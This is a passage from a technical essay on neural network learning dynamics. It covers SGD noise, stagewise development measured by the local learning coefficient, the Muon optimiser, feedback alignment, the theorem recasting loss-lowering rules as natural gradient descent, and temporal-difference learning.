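Noise can have a larger effect than step size, because it keeps the error from vanishing. Suppose the training examples disagree, so that the target in the two-weight network alternates between 2 and 4. With $\eta = 0.01$, the error stays close to 1 in size. Each step then removes about one ten-thousandth of the difference $a^2 - b^2$, and after 100,000 steps practically none is left. Noise has moved the network along the curve $ab = 3$ to the point where the weights are equal, even though the average loss is the same everywhere on that curve.

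Noise doesn't seem to change the order of learning, at least in linear networks. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation for each mode under random batches, assuming balanced layers and no interference between modes. The network still learns the modes from strongest to weakest, but usually more slowly. The same pattern appeared in experiments where the two assumptions held only roughly.

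They also calculated that noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned it. In a network with two layers of weights, trained on labels without errors, the peak comes when the mode is half learned. Corlouer and colleagues describe the peak as predicting when the network learns a feature, but by then the network has already learned much of it.

Researchers disagree about whether noise changes the final solution in realistic networks. The review by Corlouer and colleagues cites a proof that noise favours sparser solutions in networks like the one in the table. It also cites experiments on convolutional networks and transformers in which training with high noise and then low noise led to the same solution as training with low noise throughout. Those experiments used fresh data at every step, a setting in which noise may matter less.

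### Stages in a small transformer

Nobody can solve the equations for a language model, but researchers can save copies of its parameters, called checkpoints, during training and examine them. Developmental interpretability is the attempt to understand a network by studying how its internal structure forms. In a leading example, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer of about 3 million parameters, with two layers of attention heads, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text.

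They looked for stages with a measure called the local learning coefficient, or LLC. It comes from singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models in which many parameter settings can have the same effect. The two-weight network shows what it measures. Suppose we tolerate any weights near a given minimum whose loss is below $\epsilon$. They form a strip along the curve $ab = s$, and the strip's width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. If we divide the tolerance by four, the area halves. In general, the volume of tolerable settings shrinks roughly as

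$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor, and $\lambda$ is the LLC. For the two-weight network it is ½.

Each direction in which the loss rises with the square of distance contributes ½ to the LLC. A direction in which it rises with the fourth power contributes ¼, and a flat direction contributes nothing. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of parameters that the data determine. It doesn't measure how steep the loss is, because making every slope ten times steeper leaves the LLC unchanged.

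The LLC cannot be calculated directly for a transformer, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated it by sampling. From each checkpoint they ran 20 random walks of 200 steps, in which the parameters moved towards lower loss, with random noise added and a pull back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is proportional to how far the average loss on the walks exceeds the loss at the checkpoint. Strictly, the LLC is defined only at a minimum, and a network in mid-training is not at one, but the estimates were stable when the pull was strong enough. They plotted the estimates against training time and put a boundary between stages wherever the curve levelled off.

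| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use the positions of tokens and learned common sequences of three or four |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token developed, and the LLC fell |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model became better at using its context |
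| LM5 | 17,000 to the end | No significant change found |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It depends on the previous-token heads that form in the stage before, so the order of the last two changes makes sense. Even earlier, during LM2, the future members of this circuit had begun to exchange information, though neither their attention patterns nor the model's predictions showed it yet.

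A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned to always predict zero, which is the best guess that ignores the examples. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use the examples. In the next two stages it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. In the same period, many weights in its last normalisation layer, which rescales the signals before the output, shrank to zero, and the LLC fell.

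The boundaries came from the LLC alone, without any knowledge of induction heads, and similar ones appeared in repeat runs with different random seeds, so the match with behaviour is unlikely to be an accident. However, the search for matching changes came afterwards, and the last stage of each model has no matching change. Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that other transformers develop in the same way or that changes in the LLC cause the changes in behaviour. A later version of the paper drops the word "drives" from its title.

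The falling LLC also makes it hard to explain these stages with the theory of linear networks, in which each stage adds a mode and the solution becomes more complex. A fall in the LLC means that the transformer became simpler, and nobody has a full explanation for that.

### Does the method work on larger models?

Several follow-ups also studied small models, but in finer detail, using susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracked susceptibilities through the stages of the 3-million-parameter model. *Patterning* (2026) changed the training data. When the data contained more of the repeated sequences that induction heads exploit, the model's response to such sequences rose earlier and more steeply. When the experimenters suppressed these sequences, the response almost vanished. Because the experimenters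 changed the data instead of looking for a match afterwards, this is evidence that the data control the timing. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found responses to hundreds of patterns in the 14-million-parameter model Pythia-14M, and reports that the structure persists at other sizes.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC at checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and compared it with how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher LLC were generally harder to compress. For compression that stores each weight less precisely, the relationship was linear over much of training. This is a useful check on the LLC estimates, since nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, but it concerns the complexity of whole models, not the appearance of particular circuits.

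Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran a more direct test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first found a circuit in Pythia-1B without using the LLC. Its 26 heads and other components help match closing brackets to opening ones. Removing the information that these components store about open brackets cut the model's accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same size had little effect. They then measured the geometry of the loss around all 144 components at 154 checkpoints, and compared it with how much the predictions changed when they removed each component.

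Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's curvature had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in its effect. But pairing each component's curvature with the typical effect across the whole model gave almost the same figure, 0.50, so most of the relationship was a trend that all the components shared. At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by an LLC estimate gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removal, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

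The standard sampling method was also less local than its name implies. In Pythia-1B, the random walks moved each weight by several times its size and changed the model's predictions. When Ji and colleagues kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate. In their regression model, however, Hoogland and colleagues had found that the LLC showed clear boundaries that curvature statistics did not.

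One possible reconciliation is that the wide-ranging walks detect something about development, but not the local geometry the theory describes. In Pythia-1B, the standard estimate rose as the model learned to track the distance to the last open bracket (a correlation of 0.46), but none of the strictly local measures did. This suggests the LLC curves could still be useful for finding stages even if the theory behind them needs changing.

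So far the method has only found stages after they happened. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that nobody has used the LLC to predict a transition. A warning before a model acquires a new ability would require such a prediction.

### Whether the optimiser can be left out

The transformer results do not require a description of learning without an optimiser. Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint requires the parameters, the data and the loss. The random walk used in the estimate follows its own rule, and does not use the optimiser that produced the checkpoint or any memory that optimiser kept.

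The trajectory is essential in the two-weight network because the results describe it. Every line of the derivation also uses the optimiser's rule, which is that each weight moves along its negative gradient. We can stop treating the optimiser as a separate object, but we can't leave out its rule, and changing the rule can reverse the order of learning.

One example is Muon, an optimiser that DeepSeek has used for its V4 language model. It takes the matrix of gradients for a layer and makes all its modes equally strong before applying the update. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version without momentum. For the two pairs of weights above, this version makes every weight grow at a constant speed of 1 until its pair reaches the target. The weak signal reaches half its target at $t = 0.68$ and the strong one at $t = 1.19$. The network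 learns both from the beginning, with no pause between them, and finishes the weaker one first. The conserved quantity also changes, from $a^2 - b^2$ to $a - b$.

Dragutinović and colleagues prove a similar result for simplified attention, and credit the one for linear networks to earlier work. In their result, gradient flow learns one head at a time, while simplified Muon learns them all together. They also trained a two-layer transformer to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with ordinary gradient descent on random batches, it could also count in steps of −2, which were not in its training data, almost as well as in steps of 2. After training with Muon, it counted badly in steps of −2. The model trained with gradient descent relied mainly on one head, while the one trained with Muon used both heads more equally.

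Learning in stages is not always an advantage. In another experiment, each image of a handwritten digit also contained a pixel whose position revealed which digit it was. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied mainly on the digit's shape and did better than Muon on images without the pixel, but when it was bright, gradient descent relied mainly on the pixel and did worse.

These models are small, and Dragutinović and colleagues did not test the difference at larger scale, where no one knows how to train stably with plain gradient descent. Other learning rules sometimes produce stages too. Zhang and colleagues cite examples from reinforcement learning and from predictive coding, a model of learning in the brain. They suggest that the common cause is that a network's units are interchangeable, which doesn't depend on the optimiser. The Muon result shows that interchangeable units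 are not enough by themselves to produce stages.

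## Feedback alignment: why any rule that lowers a loss can be written as gradient descent

Muon computes the gradient, then alters it before using it. Feedback alignment, a learning rule proposed as a possible model of the brain, computes the gradient only for the last layer of a network. It can train small networks about as well as the standard method, even though its early updates sometimes make the loss worse. A recent theorem shows that it is nevertheless a form of gradient descent, as is every rule that steadily lowers a loss, provided we may choose how to measure distance between parameter settings. The proof takes only a few lines, but it is much less clear how much the theorem explains.

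### Errors sent back through random weights

Training a network with several layers requires working out how much each early weight contributed to an error at the output. The standard method, backpropagation, passes the error backwards through the network, multiplying it by the same weights that carried the signal forwards. If a brain used this method, each neuron would need information about the strengths of synapses further along the pathway. Signals travel back along nerve fibres far too slowly to provide it. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.

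Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, found a simple way round it. Suppose a first layer of weights $W_0$ turns the input $x$ into hidden activity, and a second layer $W$ turns that activity into the output. If $e$ is the target minus the output, the two methods change the first layer by

$$\Delta W_0 \propto W^\top e\,x^\top \ \text{(backpropagation)}, \qquad \Delta W_0 \propto B\,e\,x^\top \ \text{(feedback alignment)},$$

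where $B$ is a matrix of random numbers that never changes. The second layer learns in the same way under both. On a standard test with handwritten digits, networks trained by feedback alignment had an average error of 2.1%, against 2.4% for backpropagation.

At the start, $B$ is unrelated to $W$, so the signal it sends back is at about 90° to the one backpropagation would send. The angle soon shrinks, though it never reaches zero. Since $B$ is fixed, $W$ must have moved towards it.

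The two-weight network shows how this can happen. Its loss is $\tfrac12(s - ab)^2$, and feedback alignment replaces the weight $b$ in the first equation by a fixed number $\beta$:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \beta\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab).$$

If $s = 3$, $\beta = 1$, and training starts from $a = 0$ and $b = -0.5$, the feedback initially has the wrong sign. Reducing the error would require $a$ to fall, but it rises, and the loss climbs from 4.5 to about 5.1. The positive $a$ pushes $b$ upwards, so the loss soon begins to fall and is back at 4.5 by $t = 0.32$. Training ends at $a = 2$ and $b = 1.5$, whose product is 3. The angle between the update and the negative gradient shrinks from 180° at the start to about 10° at the end. Lillicrap and colleagues describe the same mechanism in full-sized networks, where information about $B$ builds up in $W_0$ and then passes into $W$.

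The network would still make predictions if someone deleted the feedback weights after training, so this system has a separable updating part. But its update is not the ordinary gradient of any function. If it were, the derivative of $a$'s rate of change with respect to $b$, which is $-a$, would equal the derivative of $b$'s rate of change with respect to $a$, which is $3 - 2ab$.

### Steepest descent depends on how we measure distance

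The negative gradient is usually described as the direction of steepest descent, the one that lowers the loss most for a step of a given length. Which direction that is depends on how we measure length. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which the loss is $(x - 1)^2$ and $x$ starts at 2. Gradient flow in $x$ takes it to 1.82 by time 0.1. If we follow the gradient in $\sqrt{x}$ instead, $x$ reaches 1.29 in the same time. Both paths lead to the minimum, and the loss function gives no reason to prefer either.

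We can specify how to measure a step's length by choosing a metric, a symmetric positive-definite matrix $M$ that gives a small step $d$ the squared length $d^\top M d$. (Positive-definite means that $d^\top M d > 0$ for every nonzero $d$.) Among small steps of equal length under this metric, the step along $-M^{-1}\nabla L$ lowers the loss most. Following this direction is natural gradient descent, which is ordinary gradient descent when $M$ is the identity matrix.

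The name comes from Amari's *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*, which used one particular metric, the Fisher information. This metric measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities the model assigns to data. The name now often covers any metric, and the theorem needs this wider sense.

### The theorem and its proof

Let $g$ be the velocity that a learning rule gives to the parameters, and let $y = -\nabla L$ be the negative gradient. By the chain rule, $dL/dt = -y \cdot g$. The loss therefore falls exactly when $y \cdot g > 0$, which means that the angle $\psi$ between the two vectors is less than 90°. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2026), in *Effective Learning Rules as Natural Gradient Descent*, prove that some metric $M$ then satisfies

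$$Mg = y, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad g = -M^{-1}\nabla L.$$

With a single parameter this is obvious. The metric is the positive number $y/g$, and the rule is gradient descent with a varying learning rate. With $D$ parameters, $M$ also has to turn $g$ until it points along $y$. Choose vectors $u_1, \dots, u_{D-1}$ that span all the directions at right angles to $g$, and let

$$M = \frac{y\,y^\top}{y \cdot g} + \sum_{i=1}^{D-1} u_i u_i^\top.$$

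When this matrix acts on $g$, the sum contributes nothing and the first term gives $y$. It is symmetric, because each term is. For any vector $x$,

$$x^\top M x = \frac{(x \cdot y)^2}{y \cdot g} + \sum_{i=1}^{D-1} (x \cdot u_i)^2.$$

This can't be negative. It is zero only if $x$ is at right angles to $y$ and to every $u_i$. Being at right angles to every $u_i$ makes $x$ a multiple of $g$, and since $y \cdot g > 0$, the only multiple of $g$ at right angles to $y$ is zero. So $M$ is positive-definite. Conversely, if $Mg = y$ for some metric $M$, then $y \cdot g = g^\top M g > 0$.

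Shoji and colleagues also show that every metric satisfying $Mg = y$ has this form. Many do, because the vectors $u_i$ may have any lengths. To compare the metrics they use the condition number, which is the largest eigenvalue of $M$ divided by the smallest. It is 1 when all directions count equally and grows as the metric stretches some directions more than others. The smallest value that any valid metric can have is

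$$\kappa = \frac{1 + |\sin\psi|}{1 - |\sin\psi|},$$

and this metric achieves it:

$$M = \frac{y\,y^\top}{y \cdot g} + \frac{y \cdot y}{y \cdot g}\left(I - \frac{g\,g^\top}{g \cdot g}\right).$$

A positive-definite matrix has to stretch space unevenly to turn a vector. The formula gives a smallest condition number of about 1.4 for a turn of 10°, 5.8 for 45° and 13,000 for 89°.

For a worked example, take the loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$ at the point $\theta = (1, 0)$, and suppose the rule moves the parameters with velocity $g = (-1, 2)$. The negative gradient is $y = (-1, 0)$, so $y \cdot g = 1$ and the loss is falling, although most of the motion is sideways. The formula gives

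$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this by $(-1, 2)$ gives $(-1, 0)$. The eigenvalues are about 1.894 and 0.106, so their ratio is about 17.9. The angle is 63.4° and its sine is 0.894, so the general formula gives the same ratio.

### Setbacks, large steps and noise

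Feedback alignment fails the condition $y \cdot g > 0$ at the start of the two-weight run, when the loss is rising. Shoji and colleagues allow for such setbacks by applying the improvement condition to a time window of length $m$, so that $L(t+m) < L(t)$. The average loss over the window from $t$ to $t + m$ then falls at every moment, because

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left[\frac{1}{m}\int_t^{t+m} L(s)\,ds\right] = \frac{L(t+m) - L(t)}{m} < 0,$$

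and the theorem applies to this average. In the two-weight run, any window longer than 0.32 will do. But the averaged loss is a different function from the original one. To find its value at some parameter setting, we have to run the learning rule from there for a time $m$. It therefore depends on the rule as well as on the task.

One can handle a loss that changes with time by treating time as an extra parameter. This is valid, but it includes some odd cases. For example, if a task gets easier by itself, a learner whose parameters never change also counts as performing natural gradient descent.

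Finite steps are harder to handle because a step can lower the loss overall even if the loss rises at first. One solution is to replace the gradient with a discrete gradient, a vector whose dot product with the whole step equals the change in the loss. Every step that lowers the loss then has the required form. Using the ordinary gradient at the starting point instead requires a small enough step, and the maximum size depends on how the loss curves along the step.

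Shoji and colleagues give a counterexample for large steps. The loss is $-\theta + 2\sin\theta$, and the rule starts at zero and adds $2\pi$ to $\theta$ each time. Every step lowers the loss by $2\pi$. The slope is $+1$ before and after every step, so gradient descent would decrease $\theta$, while the rule increases it, jumping over a hill to a lower point. Writing the rule as gradient descent would require a negative metric, but a metric must be positive. Their bound limits the step to half its original length, but the bound has to be recalculated for each step length. For example, a step 0.4 times as long as the original still lowers the loss, to −1.34, and still starts uphill.

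The claim for noisy rules is that if the loss falls on average and the steps are small, the average update can be written as natural gradient descent. This also requires the average update itself to point downhill. Suppose the loss is $-\theta^2$, which peaks at 0, and $\theta$ is 0.1. A rule that moves a distance $\eta$ left or right with equal probability lowers the loss by $\eta^2$ on average, however small $\eta$ is. But its average update is zero, and multiplying zero by a matrix cannot give the nonzero gradient.

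Shoji and colleagues also applied the construction to feedback alignment, training a two-layer linear network to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST. Because they trained on small batches, they measured progress by the test loss averaged over 300 steps. This average fell, although the loss itself sometimes rose, and they calculated the metric's eigenvalues during training. The theorem guarantees a metric whenever the average falls, so the experiment illustrates the construction but doesn't test it.

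### Earlier versions, and what happens at a rest point

Bárta, Chill and Fašangová proved the continuous theorem in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* (2012), before it was applied to learning. It covers any continuous flow with a strict Lyapunov function. Shoji and colleagues credit this result and apply it with the loss as the Lyapunov function. They add, among other things, the condition number, averaging over time and the treatment of noise.

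The 2012 theorem provides a metric only where the system is moving. Another experiment of Shoji and colleagues shows why this matters. They took a linear system $d\theta/dt = A\theta$ that always settles at zero but whose matrix $A$ is not symmetric, so that it is not the ordinary gradient of any function. They solved $PA + A^\top P = -I$ for a matrix $P$, which makes $\theta^\top P\theta$ a loss that always falls, and computed the metric along a trajectory. The worked example above belongs to a system of this kind:

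$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The velocity at $(1, 0)$ is $(-1, 2)$, and solving for $P$ recovers the loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$. The parameters spiral into the origin, always moving at 63.4° to the negative gradient.

At $(1, 0)$ the best metric is the one already calculated. At $(0, 1)$ it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

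These matrices are constant along each axis, so the metric has no single limit at the origin. Bárta's *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* proves that no metric extends to the centre of such a spiral, whichever twice-differentiable Lyapunov function is used as the loss. Near the rest point the gradient is roughly $H\theta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, so the metric there would have to satisfy $A = -M^{-1}H$. Such a product has only real eigenvalues, but a spiral has complex ones (here $-1 \pm 2i$). The regression example with momentum also spirals into its rest point, so no metric extends to that point either.

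*Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional* (Brooks and Maas, 2022) works out when a smooth metric can include the rest points. The function must fall along the flow, and the flow near each rest point must also meet a symmetry condition, which in the spiral example would require $A$ to be symmetric. The paper mentions a case from probability theory in which a particle hops at random between the sites of a ring, but only clockwise. Its probabilities approach the uniform distribution, and the relative entropy, a standard measure of their distance from it, always falls. Yet the process is not a gradient flow of the relative entropy for any metric that includes the rest point. It would be one if clockwise and anticlockwise hops were equally frequent.

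The spiral can also be described without leaving out the origin. McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, write systems with a Lyapunov function as a matrix, not necessarily symmetric, times the function's gradient. For the spiral, their formula gives the constant matrix $A$. It splits into $-I$, which moves the parameters downhill, and a rotation, which moves them along a contour of equal loss. This seems better than a symmetric metric that varies from point to point, because it separates the motion that lowers the loss from the motion that doesn't. They also treat finite steps, using discrete gradients.

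### What a metric made to fit can explain

In the two-weight example, ordinary gradient flow and the simplified Muon are both natural gradient descent on the same loss, yet they finish learning the two signals in opposite orders. So we can't predict what a network will learn first just from knowing that its rule is natural gradient descent for some metric. We can infer only that the loss falls, which we already had to know to construct the metric.

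We can't get more out of the theorem without restricting the metric. A symmetric matrix for $D$ parameters has $D(D+1)/2$ independent entries, and the equation $Mg = y$ fixes only $D$ of them. With a million parameters, about 500 billion numbers remain free at every point of the path. In the two-parameter example one number remains free, and any positive $\alpha$ gives a valid metric:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 + 0.8\alpha & 0.4\alpha \\ 0.4\alpha & 0.2\alpha \end{pmatrix}.$$

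The choice of loss adds more freedom. The spiral lowers both $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$ and $\theta_1^2 + 2\theta_2^2$ everywhere. At the point $(1, 1)$ the smallest condition number is 17.9 for the first loss and 198 for the second, although the parameters move in the same way. For any loss and any update that is not at right angles to the gradient, either the update or its reverse is natural gradient descent on that loss.

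Surace and colleagues raised this objection in neuroscience before Shoji and colleagues' theorem appeared. In many theories, some quantity in the brain follows the gradient of a cost. They argue that such a theory predicts little until it specifies the metric, because each metric gives a different path. They describe a 2007 model of how a neuron adjusts its sensitivity, which used ordinary distance as the metric for its two parameters. A 2013 model with the same cost used the Fisher metric and predicted different changes.

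Shoji and colleagues go much further, holding that their results support the idea that the gradient is "a fundamental object underlying all learning processes". In an earlier version, *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (2024), they conjectured that any sequence of updates that improves a scalar measure has natural gradient form. In the 2026 version, they conjecture that such a sequence is steepest descent under some norm, which is a more general way to measure the size of a step. If the loss is fixed, the $2\pi$ rule refutes both conjectures, because in one dimension every norm gives the same downhill direction. If we may choose a different loss, the rule is gradient descent on $-\theta$, but then almost any sequence would qualify.

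Their view is partly right. A rule that lowers a smooth loss by small, noise-free steps has to move partly along the negative gradient, whether or not anything in the system computes a gradient. Finding a synapse that doesn't follow the ordinary gradient therefore doesn't rule out gradient descent in the brain. But this already follows from the inequality $y \cdot g > 0$, without the metric.

The theorem also helps to settle an apparent contradiction. Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, study networks in which some synapses change in the opposite direction to the gradient rule, as the variety of synapses in the brain suggests they might. They say that the resulting dynamics are not gradient descent on any objective. This is true if we measure distance in the ordinary way, which is what they mean. One of their examples is the two-weight network with the sign of the second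 equation reversed:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -a\,(s - ab).$$

The sum $a^2 + b^2$ now stays constant, so the weights move round a circle. If $s = 3$ and the weights start at 2 and −2, ordinary gradient flow never reaches a solution. With the reversed sign, the weights travel round to −1.16 and −2.58, whose product is 3. After the first instant, the loss keeps falling until the weights get there, so on this path the rule is natural gradient descent for a suitable metric. If the weights start at 1 and −1, their circle is too small to reach a solution and they go round it forever. As in the two-player game, no scalar can keep falling while the weights repeatedly return to the same points, so no metric can make this gradient descent.

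Ninou and colleagues found that solutions in larger networks can remain stable when a minority of the neurons feeding the output have reversed rules. The maximum number of these neurons depends on the sizes of the network's layers.

The smallest condition number depends only on the angle $\psi$, so it contains no more information than the angle does. Shoji and colleagues suggest using it to judge feedback matrices, because a large value should mean slow convergence. They support this with an upper bound on convergence time, which applies when the loss is bowl-shaped and the metric hardly changes. However, a large value does not always mean slow convergence. The spiral has a condition number of 17.9, yet its distance from the minimum shrinks as $e^{-t}$, exactly as under ordinary gradient flow, where the condition number is 1. The sideways motion does not slow convergence because the rule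 adds it to the downhill motion.

### Choosing the assumptions first

A metric explains more if we choose it before looking at the path. Amari's Fisher metric comes from the model, regardless of the rule that trains it. Using this metric, he proved that a learner that sees each example only once can eventually estimate the parameters as accurately as one that uses all the examples together. For biology, Surace and colleagues similarly recommend proposing a metric on physical grounds, such as the energy a synapse needs to become more reliable, and then checking whether the observed changes fit it. The measurements they discuss fit a metric that uses ordinary distance over two properties of a synapse, but there are probably too few of them to rule out one based on energy.

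Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, begin even earlier, by asking which rule would be best for a learner with given costs and knowledge. They treat a learning rule as a policy, a recipe for choosing the next move from the present situation. In the simplest version, the learner chooses a whole future path that minimises

$$J = \int_0^\infty \left(\frac{1}{2\eta}\left\|\frac{d\theta}{dt}\right\|^2 + k\,L(\theta)\right)e^{-\gamma t}\,dt.$$

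The first term penalises moving fast and the second penalises a high loss. The factor $e^{-\gamma t}$ discounts the future, so a large $\gamma$ describes a learner that gives little weight to later times.

Gradient descent is the best policy for a very short-sighted learner, and momentum appears when the learner plans further ahead. If we measure speed with a metric chosen in advance, the short-sighted policy becomes natural gradient descent. A far-sighted learner may accept a higher loss for a while. In one example, the loss has two valleys, and the best path climbs out of the shallower one to reach the deeper one.

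The horizon also affects how evenly learning proceeds. For a loss of $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, the best path shrinks $\theta$ exponentially at the rate

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\gamma^2 + \eta k h} - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma.$$

When $\gamma$ is large, the convergence rate is nearly proportional to the curvature $h$, so a direction with four times the curvature converges about four times as fast. When $\gamma$ is zero, the rate is proportional to $\sqrt{h}$, so the same direction converges only twice as fast. Vastola and colleagues built an approximate optimiser from the $\gamma = 0$ case. On two small image-classification tasks, it generally did better than stochastic gradient descent and about as well as the popular optimiser Adam or worse.

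They also explain some rules that aren't ordinary gradients. Suppose the parameters drift by themselves, as synapses do when they weaken with disuse, and the learner is penalised only for departing from that drift. If the drift has a rotating part, the best path can be a spiral. This would explain the sideways motion of the spiral in the worked example, which is only described by the metric $M$.

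Vastola and colleagues criticise Shoji and colleagues for assuming that natural gradient descent is optimal. That seems unfair, since the theorem is about how a rule can be written and doesn't depend on the rule being good. The more important difference is that Vastola and colleagues derive their rule from stated assumptions, so it may not match what a real system does.

This advantage disappears if we choose the assumptions to fit the rule. Any rule becomes optimal if we set the drift equal to it and give the loss a negligible weight. Vastola and colleagues don't claim to have matched their assumptions to particular systems, and expect that to be harder than deriving the rules. Matching them to a synapse would mean measuring how its strength drifts when it isn't learning.

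## Temporal-difference learning and two-player games: rules that are not the gradient of any loss

Feedback alignment starts from a loss, so one can check whether the rule lowers it, but temporal-difference (TD) learning has no such loss. TD learning is one of the main methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards as it acts. It moves each prediction of future reward towards the next prediction. Its average update is usually not the gradient of any function, yet it converges under the right conditions. In two-player games, the players' combined update also need not be the gradient of a single loss, and in some games the players never settle.

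### Learning one prediction from the next

*An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) explains temporal-difference (TD) learning with a stock-market example. Suppose a program predicts each day where an index will end the year. A conventional method waits for the final figure before correcting its predictions. If Tuesday's prediction is much lower than Monday's, TD learning immediately lowers the predictions for situations like Monday's.

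In reinforcement learning the usual thing to predict is the value of a state, which is the expected total of future rewards when the program chooses its actions by a fixed policy. A discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes distant rewards count for less. When the program moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, TD learning changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\left[r + \gamma V_\theta(s') - V_\theta(s)\right]\nabla V_\theta(s),$$

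where $V_\theta(s)$ is the predicted value and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If $r + \gamma V_\theta(s')$ were a fixed target, this would be an ordinary gradient step on half the squared error. But the target depends on $\theta$ too, and the rule ignores that dependence.

With linear features, the prediction is $V_\theta(s) = \phi(s)^\top\theta$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers describing the state. Averaged over the states visited, the update becomes

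$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = b - A\theta, \qquad b = \mathbb{E}[r\,\phi], \qquad A = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi\,(\phi - \gamma\phi')^\top\right],$$

with $\phi'$ for the features of the next state.

Three states visited in a fixed cycle, 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, are enough to show the difficulty. Leaving state 3 earns a reward of 1, the other moves earn nothing, and $\gamma = 0.9$. With a separate parameter for each state,

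$$A = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The derivative test that feedback alignment failed requires $A$ to be symmetric here. But $A_{12} = -0.3$ and $A_{21} = 0$, so the update is not the gradient of any function. The entries differ because the update to state 1's prediction depends on state 2's prediction, but not the reverse.

### What falls when TD learning converges

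The three predictions nevertheless converge to the correct values, which are about 2.99, 3.32 and 3.69. Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, give a short proof that covers any linear features, provided they are not redundant. Let $\theta^*$ be the fixed point, and let $\xi$ and $\xi'$ be the differences between its predictions and the present ones, for the current state and the next. Then

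$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2 = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\xi\,(\xi - \gamma\xi')\right] \le -2(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\xi^2].$$

The inequality depends on where the data come from. If the program follows the policy it is evaluating, then in the long run it enters and leaves each state equally often. So $\xi$ and $\xi'$ have the same distribution, and the average of their product can't exceed the average of $\xi^2$.

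The squared distance to $\theta^*$ is therefore a strict Lyapunov function, so the theorem about natural gradient descent applies with this distance as the loss. In the three-state cycle, though, $A$ has complex eigenvalues, so no metric extends to the fixed point. Nobody could have used the squared distance to design the rule, because computing it requires knowing $\theta^*$.

The distance to $\theta^*$ may also not be the quantity we care about, because it can fall steadily while the predictions get worse. Suppose the three states in the cycle share one parameter, with features 1, 2 and 3. The best fit to the true values is $\theta = 1.48$, where the root-mean-square error is 0.99. TD learning started there moves to $\theta^* = 0.73$, where the error is 1.90. Bhandari and colleagues quote a bound on this loss of accuracy, under which the final error is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times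 the smallest possible error, or 2.3 times for $\gamma = 0.9$.

Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, found a closer connection with gradients. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part, and the antisymmetric part of $A$ has no effect on the speed at which the squared distance to $\theta^*$ changes. The symmetric part alone would give gradient descent on a quadratic function, which they work out:

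$$f(\theta) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\xi^2] + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\xi' - \xi)^2\right].$$

From any given point, TD learning and gradient descent on $\tfrac12 f$ approach $\theta^*$ equally fast. But their paths differ, and $f$ can rise for a while under TD learning. Liu and Olshevsky describe TD as attempting to minimise $f$, which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports.

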